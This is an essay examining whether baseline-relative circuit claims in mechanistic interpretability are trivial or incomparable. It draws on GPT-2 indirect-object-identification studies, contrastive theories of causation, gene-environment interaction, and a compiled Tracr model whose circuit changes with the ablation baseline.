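# Trivialization and Incommensurability Objections to Baseline-Relative Circuit Claims

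## Circuits, baselines and the two objections

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Much of this research produces circuit claims, which attribute a particular behaviour, such as completing a certain kind of sentence, to a small part of a network. To test such a claim, researchers replace the activity of a part of the network with other activity, called the baseline, then run the network again and measure how much the output changes. The choice of baseline can decide whether the part looks important.

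If circuit claims hold only relative to a baseline, two objections arise. The trivialization objection is that the claims are empty, because every part of a network matters relative to some baseline. According to the incommensurability objection, researchers who use different baselines cannot compare or combine their results. Similar objections arise in the philosophy of causation, where contrastive theories hold that something is a cause only in contrast to some alternative. Mueller (2024) observes in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that interpretability research takes counterfactual theories of causality for granted. Roughly, these theories define a cause as something without which the effect would not have happened. They leave open what would have happened in place of the cause, which the baseline specifies in circuit research.

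### Components, edges and circuits

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has long been the usual subject of circuit research. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each token's position. Twelve layers then update these vectors. Each layer contains twelve attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions to later ones, and one MLP block, which processes the vector at each position separately. The heads and the MLP block each add their output to the vectors. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into logits, one score for every token that might come next, and tokens with higher logits are more probable.

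A component is any part of the network that a researcher can intervene on. Researchers commonly choose attention heads and MLP blocks, though some studies use single neurons. An edge is a connection that carries one component's output to another. Every component reads the running sum, which holds the outputs of everything before that component, so there are many edges. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov count 32,491 of them in GPT-2 small in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024). A circuit is a subset of these components or edges that researchers consider responsible for a behaviour.

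The best-studied circuit completes prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". The natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) generated such prompts from fifteen sentence templates with random names, places and objects, and identified 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads as involved in producing the answer. On their account, these heads together carry out a simple procedure: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Duplicate token heads detect that a name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) reduce the attention that later heads pay to the repeated name, and name mover heads copy the remaining name to the output. Several smaller classes of heads support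 these or work against them.

To measure how well the model does the task, Wang and colleagues mainly use the logit difference, the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for a chosen wrong answer:

logit difference = logit("Mary") − logit("John")

Across 100,000 prompts, the average difference was 3.56, and the model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". Anything that raises both names equally cancels out, so the metric does not measure whatever makes the model predict a name rather than "the" or "his" as the next word. The experimenters have therefore narrowed their question, before any intervention, to why the model ranks "Mary" above "John".

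### Ablation and its baselines

Ablating a component means replacing its activation (the numbers it outputs on a given prompt) with a baseline. The researcher first runs the model on the ordinary, or "clean", prompt and records the metric. The researcher then runs the model again, overwriting that one activation and letting everything downstream recompute, and records the metric a second time. The component's measured importance is the difference between the two values.

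The simplest baseline is a row of zeros, which seems to just delete the component's output. Wang and colleagues object that zero is an arbitrary value, because later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant, and removing that constant disrupts them for reasons unrelated to the task. Wang and colleagues also found the results of zero ablation noisy. Hanna and colleagues relay a related warning that zeros may be so far outside the model's normal range that the model breaks even when the ablated component is unimportant.

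Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over a set of reference prompts. An average keeps whatever is constant across the prompts and removes whatever varies, so the reference set determines what the test removes. Wang and colleagues averaged over ABC prompts, which use the same templates as the IOI prompts but with three unrelated names. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, give the example "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". Averaging over such sentences preserves the grammar and the fact that a head is outputting some name, but removes the identity of the name. Averaging over the IOI prompts themselves would have removed too little, because a name occurs twice in every one of them, and the fact of the repetition, which the model needs for the task, would have survived. An average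 can also differ from all the activations it was computed from. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) illustrates this with points on a circle, whose mean lies at the centre, where there are no points, and so treats mean ablation as only a partial solution to unnatural activations.

Resample ablation, also called activation patching or interchange intervention, takes the replacement activation from a run on a single other prompt. Its main attraction is that the model actually produces this activation on some input, but the researcher has to choose that input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists several ways to alter an IOI prompt and what each one tracks. If the prompt about John and Mary is changed so that Mary does the buying ("When John and Mary went to the store, Mary bought flowers for"), the correct answer becomes John, and its position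 moves from the second name in the sentence to the first. If the two names in the original prompt are instead exchanged throughout ("When Mary and John went to the store, Mary bought flowers for"), the answer also becomes John but remains the second name. A head that carries only the position of a name will therefore show an effect when the replacement comes from the first altered prompt, but not when it comes from the second.

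Such heads exist. Wang and colleagues patched the duplicate token heads, along with induction heads that have a similar function, using sentences with different position information. This reduced the logit difference by at least 88 per cent of the drop caused by patching the S-inhibition heads downstream. When the sentences had a different repeated name in the same position, the change was less than 8 per cent of that drop.

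Gaussian noising corrupts the input by adding random noise to the embeddings (the initial vectors) of the tokens that carry the key information. The researcher then takes the resulting activations. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, follow earlier practice and set the noise at three times the standard deviation of the embeddings. They suspect that the noise pushes the model into states it never normally enters, and they recommend swapping the key tokens for similar ones instead.

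### Necessity, sufficiency and faithfulness

Researchers can patch activations in two directions. Noising, which in Heimersheim and Nanda's usage need not involve Gaussian noise, puts a corrupted activation into a clean run to test whether the original activation was necessary to maintain the behaviour. Denoising puts a clean activation into a corrupted run to test whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour.

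Corrupting a component and restoring it can lead to different conclusions about whether it matters. Suppose a later component gives the right output only if two earlier ones both carry the right signal. Corrupting either of the earlier two breaks the output, so each is necessary, but restoring just one of them in a corrupted run does not fix it. If either signal is enough by itself, restoring one fixes the output, while corrupting one leaves it intact. GPT-2 small has something like this second arrangement. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because backup heads took over the copying. The knockout therefore makes the name movers look nearly dispensable, even though they do the copying in the undisturbed model.

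Testing a whole circuit turns the procedure around. The researcher ablates everything outside the circuit and asks how closely what remains reproduces the full model's behaviour; the degree of match is the circuit's faithfulness. Under mean ablation with ABC prompts, the circuit of 26 heads came within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, which Wang and colleagues express as 87 per cent of its performance, a figure that Miller and colleagues found to shift considerably under other ablations. Hanna and colleagues normalize the score differently:

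faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(corrupted)) / (m(clean) − m(corrupted))

Here m is the metric, m(clean) is the full model's result on clean prompts, and m(corrupted) is its result on corrupted ones. A circuit scores 1 if it does as well as the full model and 0 if it does no better than the model with every edge corrupted. The baseline enters this formula twice, by determining what the circuit receives from the rest of the network and by setting the zero of the scale.

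Testing tens of thousands of edges by hand is impractical, so several methods automate the search. ACDC, introduced in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023), works back from the output and deletes each edge whose corruption changes the chosen measure by less than a set threshold. EAP-IG (Hanna and colleagues) estimates the effect of corrupting each edge from gradients averaged along a path from the corrupted input to the clean one. Both methods need corrupted prompts, so the choice of baseline affects which edges the circuit includes, before anyone evaluates it.

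### The form of a baseline-relative claim

The measured effect of a component c relative to a baseline b is

E_b(c) = m(clean run) − m(run with c set to b)

where m is again the metric. A positive value means that the model does worse on the metric without the component's own activation. A negative value means that it does better, as happens with two heads in GPT-2 small that push against the correct name. The subscript is easy to drop in conversation ("this head matters for IOI"), but without it the expression has no value.

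A fully stated claim therefore has five parts: component c matters for a behaviour, relative to baseline b, as measured by metric m, on a set of prompts P. Wang and colleagues found, for example, that the direct connection from head 9.9 (layer and head number, counting from zero) to the output matters for naming the indirect object. The baseline is the head's activation on the same sentence with three unrelated names, the metric is the average logit difference, and the prompts come from the fifteen templates.

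Recent definitions include some of this. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, evaluate a circuit only "together with a patching setting", which specifies what the researcher replaces and where the replacement values come from. Miller and colleagues divide the method further into six choices: how finely to divide the network, whether to ablate components, edges or whole paths, which value to insert, at which token positions, in which direction, and whether to ablate the circuit or its surroundings. In practice, according to *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), researchers often leave the replacement value, the metric and the reference distribution implicit, even though results depend on them.

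A toy network shows the dependence in its barest form. It has three components, a, b and c (here b is a component, and the baselines appear as explicit numbers), and its output is

2a + b + 0c

On the clean prompt, a = 3 and b = 4, so the output is 10 whatever c is. The metric is the output, and we replace one component at a time.

| Baseline | Effect of a | Effect of b | Effect of c |
|---|---|---|---|
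| a = 0, b = 0 (zero ablation) | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| a = 3, b = −1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| a = 1, b = 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Under zero ablation, a is more important than b. Against the contrast a = 3, b = −1, a has no effect and b has an effect of 5. Against a = 1, b = 4, a is again more important. Each of the nine entries is the component's weight times the distance between its clean value and its baseline value, so an effect can be zero for two reasons. Component c has a weight of zero, so it has no effect under any baseline. Component a has the largest weight in the network, but its effect in the second row is zero because its baseline value there equals its clean value.

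Faithfulness also changes with the baseline. If the proposed circuit is *a* alone and the rest is ablated, the output is 6, 5 or 10 depending on the row, which is 60, 50 or 100 per cent of the full output. On Hanna and colleagues' normalized scale, the scores are 0.6, 0 and 1. No entry is vague or a matter of taste, because anyone who does the calculation with a given baseline gets the same verdict.

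### The two objections stated

The trivialization objection concerns the content of a single claim. It runs as follows.

1. A component matters for a behaviour only relative to a baseline: c matters relative to b when E_b(c) differs from zero by more than some threshold.
2. For every component of a trained network there is a baseline relative to which it matters.
3. Nothing about the network or the behaviour makes one baseline the right one.
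4. So every component matters for the behaviour, relative to a baseline as good as any other.
5. A claim that is equally true of every component does not set the members of a circuit apart from the rest of the network.
6. Therefore the claim that the members of a circuit matter for the behaviour is empty.

The toy component c is an exception to the premise that every component matters relative to some baseline. The premise is therefore restricted to trained networks, where a defender of the objection would expect weights of exactly zero to be rare. In GPT-2 small, a researcher can construct the required baseline for any head. The model adds every head's output to the same running sum, so the researcher can replace the chosen head's output at the last position with an enormous vector that favours "John". This vector outweighs everything else in the sum, and the model gives the wrong name.

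Less contrived baselines can have a similar effect, because an activation carries many kinds of information at once. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in". The model's activations encode that the text is English, that it concerns this particular landmark, and that it states a fact about a location. Plain ablation of a component disturbs the model if the component is relevant to any of these. Patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" identifies where the model stores the language, while patching from "The Louvre is in" identifies the components that deal with the landmark. The same component may therefore be indispensable in one comparison and play no role in the other.

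The incommensurability objection concerns the relation between claims.

1. A study with baseline b measures E_b(c), and a study with another baseline d measures E_d(c).
2. These are different quantities, and no general rule derives one from the other.
3. Researchers can compare or pool two results only if both measure the same quantity or a known rule converts one into the other.
4. Published circuit studies use different baselines.
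5. Therefore researchers cannot compare or pool the results of those studies. Where two studies agree, neither confirms the other, and where they disagree, neither refutes the other.

In the toy network, someone who knows only that zero ablation gave effects of 6 and 4 cannot tell what effects the contrast a = 3, b = −1 would give. They would also need the weights and the clean values. In a trained network, the effect of one component depends on what the others are doing, so finding the new effects generally requires running the experiment again.

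The variety of published methods is well documented. Miller and colleagues tabulated seven earlier studies and found that no two matched on all six methodological choices. Zhang and Nanda had already complained in 2023 that each paper tends to use its own way of corrupting prompts and its own metric. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, reports that accepted evaluation standards are still lacking, which often makes methods difficult to compare directly. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) makes the stronger claim that circuit-level evidence does not hold up under changes in analysis that a competent researcher could defend.

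The two objections are independent. If every research team had a compelling reason for its own baseline, no team's claims would be empty, but the teams might still be unable to pool them.

Defenders of circuit research have three replies available:

- **The task fixes the baseline.** The question a study asks about a behaviour already selects the contrast, a thought that *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice answering, expresses by saying that the altered prompt "essentially defines the task".
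- **Sound findings survive a change of baseline.** A result deserves belief when it holds under several different baselines, as in *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), where knocking out a group of heads abolished a model's ability to do off-by-one addition under zero ablation, mean ablation and replacement from a matched prompt alike.
- **The field can agree on a standard.** If researchers adopt a common baseline, or a common procedure for choosing one, their results measure the same quantity and they can compare them directly.

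## Contrastive causal claims in philosophy and genetics

Some philosophers of causation faced the trivialization objection before circuit research existed, when they added contrasts to the standard view that causation is a relation between two events. A contrast to the cause specifies what would have happened in its place. Counterfactual theories leave this open.

### Causes and their contrasts

Suppose that Susan steals a bicycle and the police arrest her. If she would otherwise have bought the bicycle, the theft caused her arrest, because the police would not have arrested her for buying it. If she would otherwise have stolen a scooter from the same shop, her choice of the bicycle made no difference, because the police would have arrested her anyway. The lecture *Contrastive Causation* (2015) presents both alternatives, using a different name for the thief, and traces the case to the philosopher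 Fred Dretske. *Contextual Causal Dependence and Causal Contrastivism* (Céspedes and Baumann, 2022) uses Susan's theft to introduce the contrastive view, on which a statement that names only a cause and an effect is semantically incomplete.

Jonathan Schaffer proposed in 2005 to complete such statements with two contrasts, so that causation relates four things: c rather than c* causes e rather than e*. The claim is true, roughly, if e* would have occurred had c* occurred. Schaffer, in *Causal Contextualism* (2013), illustrates this with a railway switch that has three settings. "Broken" derails the train, "local" brings it slowly to the station and "express" brings it there fast. Someone sets the switch to local, and the passengers arrive slowly. That is all that actually happens, and yet the verdict changes with the contrasts:

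| The switch is on local rather than | The passengers arrive slowly rather than | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| broken | derail | true |
| express | arrive fast | true |
| broken | arrive fast | false |
| express | derail | false |

Circuit claims already have this four-place form. The baseline is the contrast to the cause, and the metric provides the contrast to the effect. For example, a logit difference compares "Mary" with "John".

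Northcott (2008), in *Causation and contrast classes*, allows a set of alternatives on each side of a causal claim: c rather than C* causes e rather than E*. Some members of C* might have brought about a member of E* while others would not, so Northcott holds that causation is well defined only in "uniform" cases, where either all or none of them would have. For example, let E* be Susan's remaining free. If C* contains buying the bicycle and borrowing it, both would have left her free, so the claim is true. If C* contains stealing the scooter and stealing the contents of the till, neither would have, so the claim is false. If C* contains buying the bicycle and stealing the scooter, only buying the bicycle would have, so the claim has no definite truth value.

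The condition requires each alternative cause to lead to some alternative effect, but not the reverse. *Causation and contrast classes* gives the example of a defence minister whose arrival in office causes a higher budget. Every alternative minister would have to have produced some lower budget, but there may be lower budgets that none of them would have produced. Schaffer's 2005 version also required each alternative effect to follow from some alternative cause, which Northcott considers unnecessary.

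A mixed set of contrasts can combine opposite effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2003) reports an example from the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock, in which Jane smokes moderately and develops lung cancer. Moderate smoking causes lung cancer relative to not smoking, but prevents it relative to heavy smoking. Hitchcock declines to say whether moderate smoking as such causes lung cancer.

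Northcott's condition is a useful check on resample ablation, where each replacement prompt is a separate contrast and researchers usually report an average. Suppose that replacing a head's activation with its activation on any prompt in one half of the set lowers the logit difference by 4, while using prompts from the other half has no effect. The average effect is 2, which is not the effect relative to any prompt in the set. By Northcott's standard, the researcher should report two separate claims, because the claim that the head's activation causes a higher logit difference is true relative to the first half and false relative to the second.

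A defender of two-place causation can answer that no contrast is needed. To find out whether Jane's smoking caused her cancer, we need only ask whether she would have developed it had she not smoked moderately. The encyclopedia gives this as the main reply to Hitchcock's argument. However, we still have to decide what Jane does instead of smoking moderately. Northcott remarks that the causal properties of a bare negation are in general underdetermined unless a contrast is implicitly supplied. Schaffer makes a similar point with the words "if John had not kissed Mary". We imagine a handshake if "kissed" is stressed, and John kissing someone else if "Mary" is stressed. Zero ablation, which only seems to delete a component, has the same weakness.

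### The faulty step in the trivialization argument

*Contrastive Causation* gives the philosophical version of the trivialization objection. A speaker eats a full English breakfast and later gives a talk. If the speaker had eaten poisoned porridge instead, there would have been no talk, so by the contrastive account the breakfast rather than the porridge caused the talk rather than its absence. Yet nobody would say that the breakfast caused the talk. Dying in a meteorite shower would work equally well as the alternative. We can nearly always invent something that would have prevented the later event, so the same argument applies to almost any pair of events. In GPT-2 small, the enormous vector that makes any chosen head matter to the answer plays a similar role to the poisoned porridge.

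To see what follows, write M(c, b) for "component c matters relative to baseline b", with the behaviour, the metric and the prompts held constant. The objection starts from the premise

for every c there is some b such that M(c, b).

A circuit claim has the form M(c, b₀), which says that component c matters relative to b₀, the baseline that the study used. The premise that every component matters relative to some baseline does not entail this claim, because that baseline may differ between components, and only a handful of them may matter relative to b₀. In the toy network, even component *a* had no effect under one of the contrasts.

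To reach the conclusion that circuit claims are empty, the objector has to replace M(c, b₀) with

there is some b such that M(c, b).

This weaker claim, that a component matters relative to some baseline or other, is true of every component and so distinguishes none of them. In the last step of the argument, the objector substitutes it for the researchers' claim and concludes that their claim is empty. But the researchers claimed that certain components matter relative to their particular baseline, and that claim can be false.

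This answer does not require a right baseline. Even if the objector is correct that nothing about the network or the behaviour favours one baseline over the rest, M(c, b₀) is still true of some components and false of others. The encyclopedia compares this to motion. "The rock is moving" seems to attribute absolute motion to the rock, but physicists have found that there is no such thing, so the statement makes sense only relative to a frame of reference. Every rock is moving relative to some frame, but a speed measured relative to the road is still meaningful.

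In *Apt Causal Models and the Relativity of Actual Causation*, McDonald finds the same mistake in theories that define causation using causal models. Such a model consists of variables, their actual values, and equations for what would happen if someone changed those values. Philosophers who use these models generally say that one event caused another if at least one apt model gives that result, and they agree that an apt model must at least be accurate. McDonald argues that a model is accurate only relative to a space of possibilities.

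Her example is Alice, a pigeon who pecks only at scarlet things and lives in the yard of a factory that makes only scarlet and cyan paint chips. Alice sees a scarlet chip and pecks. A simple model of this has one variable for whether the chip is red and another for whether Alice pecks, and in it she pecks if and only if the chip is red. The model is accurate if we hold the factory's production fixed, because any red chip in the yard is scarlet. It is inaccurate if the chip could have been any physically possible colour, because Alice would have ignored a crimson chip, which is also red.

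Suppose a theorist counts redness as a cause whenever some accurate model represents it as one. The model of the factory yard is accurate relative to the yard, so the theorist must call redness the cause of the pecking without qualification, which is misleading at best. By similar reasoning, the Prince of Wales kills a plant by eating biscuits if the palace is so large and the greenhouse hours so short that he cannot both eat them and water it. In both cases the theorist generalizes over the space of possibilities and then leaves it out of the causal claim. McDonald instead includes the space of possibilities in the claim. Once that space is specified, she writes, it is "in no sense up to us what causes what".

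McDonald concedes that her view leaves no uniquely correct causal structure, only a correct one for each space of possibilities. Her argument explains why a complete circuit claim has to include the set of prompts as well as the baseline. In the templates that Wang and colleagues used for indirect object identification, the name that occurs twice is also that of the person who acts in the final clause. Within those prompts, a head that responds to repetition and a head that responds to the acting person could look the same, much as red and scarlet coincide in Alice's yard.

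### Which contrasts are admissible

Some philosophers reject the contrastive account without making causal claims trivial. Schaffer holds that a sentence with no stated contrast, such as "the switch's being set to local caused the passengers to arrive", can be true in one conversation and false in another. Montminy and Russo (2015), in *A Defense of Causal Invariantism*, deny this. In their view, causation relates two events, and the truth of a causal sentence depends on the circumstances of those events, not on who is discussing them.

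They apply this to a case that Hitchcock invented and Northcott elaborated. Captain shouts "Fire!" to his assistant, and Victim hears the order, ducks and survives. Northcott thinks the shout did not cause Victim's survival if a crowd was about to carry Victim out of range, but did if Captain could have given a silent signal from a balcony. Montminy and Russo share both intuitions but object that Northcott has changed the facts, so the two verdicts concern different situations. To show that the truth of a causal claim depends on the conversation, a contextualist must keep the situation fixed and change only the conversation.

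The railway switch meets that requirement, and the dispute there is about what ordinary speakers are doing when they disagree. Schaffer's opponents say that the sentence the speakers reject may be true but irrelevant. Schaffer replies that an irrelevant truth sounds irrelevant, and this sentence does not. Nobody denies that the earth is round when Kierkegaard's madman keeps repeating it, but people do deny that setting the switch to local rather than express caused the passengers to arrive. This seems a fair point about how people talk, though Schaffer does not call his arguments decisive.

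Montminy and Russo propose that "c causes e" is true if both events occur and some *relevant* alteration of c would have led to something significantly different from e. This condition has the form that caused the trouble above, "there is some alternative such that ...", but the alternatives now have to come from a restricted set. That set always includes the complete elimination of c and anything between c and its elimination, such as nine milligrams of poison in the coffee where the assassin used ten. Norms about what is usual or proper determine which other alterations are relevant. Poisoned porridge would presumably not be relevant on an ordinary morning, so the breakfast did not cause the talk. Triviality therefore requires both that the claim omit its contrast, which Schaffer rejects, and that the choice of contrasts be unlimited, which his critics reject.

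A circuit researcher does not have to settle which of them is right about English, because the researcher can state the baseline in the sentence. Choosing the baseline is harder. Causal claims need one contrast for the cause and another for the effect, and Schaffer concedes that he sees "no obvious general procedure" for recovering either from the conversation. Sometimes the question under discussion provides them. But suppose the king has eaten soup and died, and people wonder whether the two are connected. They take both the meal and the death for granted, so their question provides no alternative to the soup. Schaffer suggests that causal claims may always come with the question "What happened, and why?", which would provide both contrasts, but he admits he has no independent evidence for this.

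*Contrastive Causation* is more demanding. It holds that the contrastive theory needs a rule for admissible contrasts to work in all but the simplest cases. The lecture's example is a plant that dies of thirst. The plant would have lived if the gardener had watered it, and also if the Queen had. We blame only the gardener, and the two counterfactuals don't explain why. The lecture proposes that the contrast depends on the beliefs, desires and opportunities of the people involved, and on the presuppositions and normative commitments of whoever is analysing the case. It also concedes that "context" in this sense is vague.

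A weaker form of the trivialization objection therefore still holds. Circuit claims have content, but researchers have no general rule for deciding which baselines are admissible, and two careful teams may make true claims about different sets of heads. The task under study may partly determine which baselines are admissible.

Without a rule, a researcher can also choose the contrast after seeing the results. Suppose there are ten baselines, and each independently shows an effect for one in ten of the heads that play no part in the task. A researcher who tries all ten and reports whichever one produces an effect can find one for about 65 per cent of those heads (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Every resulting claim states its baseline and is true, but readers who don't know about the other nine baselines would be wrong to take the effect as a sign that the head belongs to the circuit. Readers therefore need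 to know how and when the researcher chose the baseline.

### Combining claims that have different contrasts

Contrastive accounts also face a version of the incommensurability objection. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Contrastivism* lists two general challenges to contrastive views: setting the contrast class and drawing inferences across contexts. These correspond closely to the two objections to circuit claims. The comparison with motion is less reassuring here, because physicists have equations that convert velocities from one frame to another, whereas someone who knows only that Susan would have stayed free if she had bought the bicycle cannot work out what would have happened if she had stolen the scooter.

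Hitchcock (2003), in *Of Humean Bondage*, accepts that there are objective causal facts but denies that there is a single causal relation for philosophers to analyse. He notes that Judea Pearl's standard book on causal modelling defines total effects, direct effects, contributing causes and several other notions, but not causation itself. Different measures can therefore coexist as long as people keep them distinct, but it does not follow that anyone can add them together.

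Schaffer has one rule for combining contrastive claims. Suppose one claim is that c rather than c* causes d rather than d*. If a second claim has d rather than d* as its cause and e rather than e* as its effect, we can conclude that c rather than c* causes e rather than e*. The middle contrast, d rather than d*, must be the same in both premises. Montminy and Russo discuss his application of the rule to a terrorist who is about to detonate a bomb with his right forefinger when a dog bites the finger off. He uses his left forefinger instead, and the bomb explodes. The bite caused him to press with his left finger, and pressing with his left finger caused the explosion, yet the bite does not seem to have caused the explosion. According to Schaffer, the middle contrast has shifted. The bite made the terrorist press with his left finger rather than his right, but the bomb exploded because he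 pressed with his left finger rather than walking away. Montminy and Russo conclude instead that this difference-making kind of causation is not transitive in general, although it is transitive where productive processes link the events.

The inference from bite to explosion fails on either reading. Circuit researchers make the same kind of inference when they assemble a circuit from separate experiments. Suppose one experiment shows that an early head affects a later head, relative to a prompt with different names, and another shows that the later head affects the output, relative to a prompt with different word order. These two results do not establish that the early head affects the output through the later one. Schaffer's rule permits the inference if both experiments contrast the same pair of activations at the later head.

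### Genes for traits and shares of causes

Biologists have faced both problems for longer than circuit researchers have. They speak of a gene for eye colour or for some disease, although every trait depends on many genes and on the environment. A gene that matters in one setting may not matter in another.

In *The Return of the Gene* (1988), Kim Sterelny and Philip Kitcher defend this way of speaking. Roughly, a variant of a gene is "for" a trait if, under standard conditions, replacing it with another variant at the same place on the chromosome would change the trait. Those conditions include the organism's other genes and its surroundings. Sterelny and Kitcher discuss a deliberately awkward example from Richard Dawkins, a gene for reading. Reading requires a brain, eyes, schools and books, and no gene contains instructions for it. But if people with an unusual variant cannot learn to read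 when others with the same schooling can, the usual variant is a gene for reading by this definition.

Their defence bears on the trivialization objection because it restricts the comparison to ordinary rival variants and standard conditions. Without that restriction, nearly every gene the body needs would count as a gene for reading, since we can imagine a variant so damaging that its carriers would die in infancy and never learn to read. With the restriction, most genes fail the test, so the claim that a given gene passes it is informative. That claim may also be false, or stop being true. In a society without writing, for example, the same difference between variants would have no effect on who reads.

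Sterelny and Kitcher's appeal to standard conditions helps less with circuits than with genes, because it narrows the choice of baseline but still leaves several candidates. In a population, "standard" fairly naturally means the variants and surroundings that are common there. The nearest equivalent in a language model is the range of activations that ordinary text produces. Restricting baselines to that range would exclude enormous vectors and perhaps zeros. It would still allow a replacement activation to come from either a sentence with different names or one with the same names in a different order, since both are ordinary English.

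Richard Lewontin's *The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes* (1974) is relevant to the incommensurability objection. Lewontin criticized attempts to say how much of a trait is due to genes and how much to environment. He observed that if two men build a wall by laying bricks separately, we can count the bricks each laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it makes no sense to ask how much of the wall each man built. The same problem arises for genes and environment whenever the effect of one depends on the state of the other.

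An invented example shows what goes wrong. Two lines of a plant grow to the following heights, in centimetres:

| | Dry soil | Wet soil |
|---|---|---|
| Line A | 10 | 30 |
| Line B | 20 | 24 |

Having line A's genes rather than line B's makes a plant 10 centimetres shorter in dry soil and 6 centimetres taller in wet soil, so there is no single answer to how much the genes contribute. The usual statistical method, the analysis of variance, appears to provide one by dividing the variation in a population into parts associated with the genes, the soil and their interaction. But the share associated with the genes depends on the mixture of soils. If half the plants of each line grow in dry soil, differences between the lines account for about 2 per cent of the variation in height. If nine tenths of each line grow in dry soil, the figure is about 49 per cent, even though each line responds to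 each soil exactly as before.

Two biologists who studied these two fields and reported 2 and 49 per cent would seem to disagree, though neither would be wrong. The average of their figures would describe neither field. This is the incommensurability objection in a well-understood setting, where we can also see its limits. The table of heights, which biologists call a norm of reaction, is the same for both fields, and anyone who has it and knows the mixture of soils can calculate either percentage. The studies can be compared only if the biologists report how each line grows under each condition, rather than just the shares.

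This precaution would matter less if the effects of genes and soil simply added up. The genes would then add the same height in any soil, though the percentages would still depend on how much the soil varied. When genes and soil interact, the height the genes add depends on the soil. The parts of trained networks also interact a great deal. For example, GPT-2 small's backup heads can stand in for its name mover heads, so the share of the work that a researcher assigns to either group depends on whether the experiment removes that group or restores it. Lewontin's argument therefore applies to percentages of a model's performance. Wang and colleagues report that their circuit achieves 87 per cent of the full model's performance, but the remaining 13 per cent is not the share that belongs to the rest of the network, because the rest might score well above 13 per cent if tested alone.

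## A compiled program whose circuit depends on the baseline

Researchers who study a trained language model do not know its correct circuit in advance, so when two baselines give two circuits, they may suspect that one is a mistake. A compiled model removes that uncertainty. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that translates short programs into the weights of a small transformer, so anyone can tell from the program what each component does. Miller and colleagues used one of these compiled models, X-Proportion, to argue that a known mechanism can still have more than one correct circuit.

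### The program and its positional edge

At each position in a string of letters, X-Proportion outputs the proportion of letters up to and including that position that are "x". For the string y, x, z, x, w the outputs are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5. The program has three steps:

1. Write 1 for every letter that is an x and 0 for every other letter.
2. For each position, select that position and all earlier ones.
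3. Average the 1s and 0s over the selected positions.

The compiled transformer has two layers, but its first attention layer and last MLP block do nothing. The first MLP block carries out step 1, and the attention head in the second layer carries out steps 2 and 3. An attention head scores every pair of positions, turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, and uses them to take an average. In this head the scores depend on position, and the compiler makes them so extreme that the selected positions share almost all the weight equally.

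The head therefore needs the 1s and 0s, which come from the MLP block, and the positions, which come directly from the input along a separate edge. That edge also carries the letters. Because the compiler stores each variable in its own dimensions of the vector, the head can read the positions without the letters, and as Miller and colleagues note, the model uses only the positional information on this edge.

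Under zero ablation of the edge, the head receives no position information, so all its scores are equal and it averages over the entire string. The string includes a start marker, which the compiler places before the first letter and which counts as 0. Two of the six places hold an x, so the output is 1/3 everywhere.

Under resample ablation, the replacement comes from another string, such as z, w, w, y, x. The letters are different, but the head receives the same positions as before. The MLP block still supplies the correct 1s and 0s, so the output does not change.

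The edge from the MLP block to the head behaves differently, as the outputs for y, x, z, x, w show:

| Edge ablated | Zero ablation | Resample ablation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5 | 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5 |
| Input to head | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5 |
| MLP block to head | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1/5 |

The edge from the MLP block is in the circuit under both baselines, but the edge from the input is in it only under zero ablation. Under resample ablation, the input edge has no effect because its baseline value equals its clean value, as happened with component *a* in the toy network. Mean ablation would give the same circuit as resample ablation, because averaging over strings of the same length also preserves the positions.

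### Three algorithms that seemed to fail

Conmy and colleagues had earlier used X-Proportion to test three methods of finding circuits automatically: their own ACDC; subnetwork probing, which learns which parts of the network it can switch off; and head importance scoring, which ranks parts by a gradient-based estimate of their effect. They scored each method against the circuit they took to be correct. The score is 1 when a method ranks every edge of that circuit above every other edge, and about 0.5 when the ranking is random.

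Conmy and colleagues included the positional edge in their correct circuit, although all three methods took their replacement activations from corrupted strings. ACDC and head importance scoring each scored only 0.679, and subnetwork probing scored 0.525. When they ran ACDC with zeros as the replacement activations, it scored 1.

Miller and colleagues kept resample ablation but removed the positional edge from the correct circuit. All three methods then recovered the circuit perfectly. This change does not explain all of the improvement in subnetwork probing and head importance scoring, because Miller and colleagues had also modified both methods to rate single edges instead of whole components. ACDC already rated edges, so it provides a cleaner comparison. It recovered the circuit perfectly whenever its baseline matched the one used to define the correct circuit, and fell short when the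 baselines differed. The same happened with a second compiled model, which reverses a sequence.

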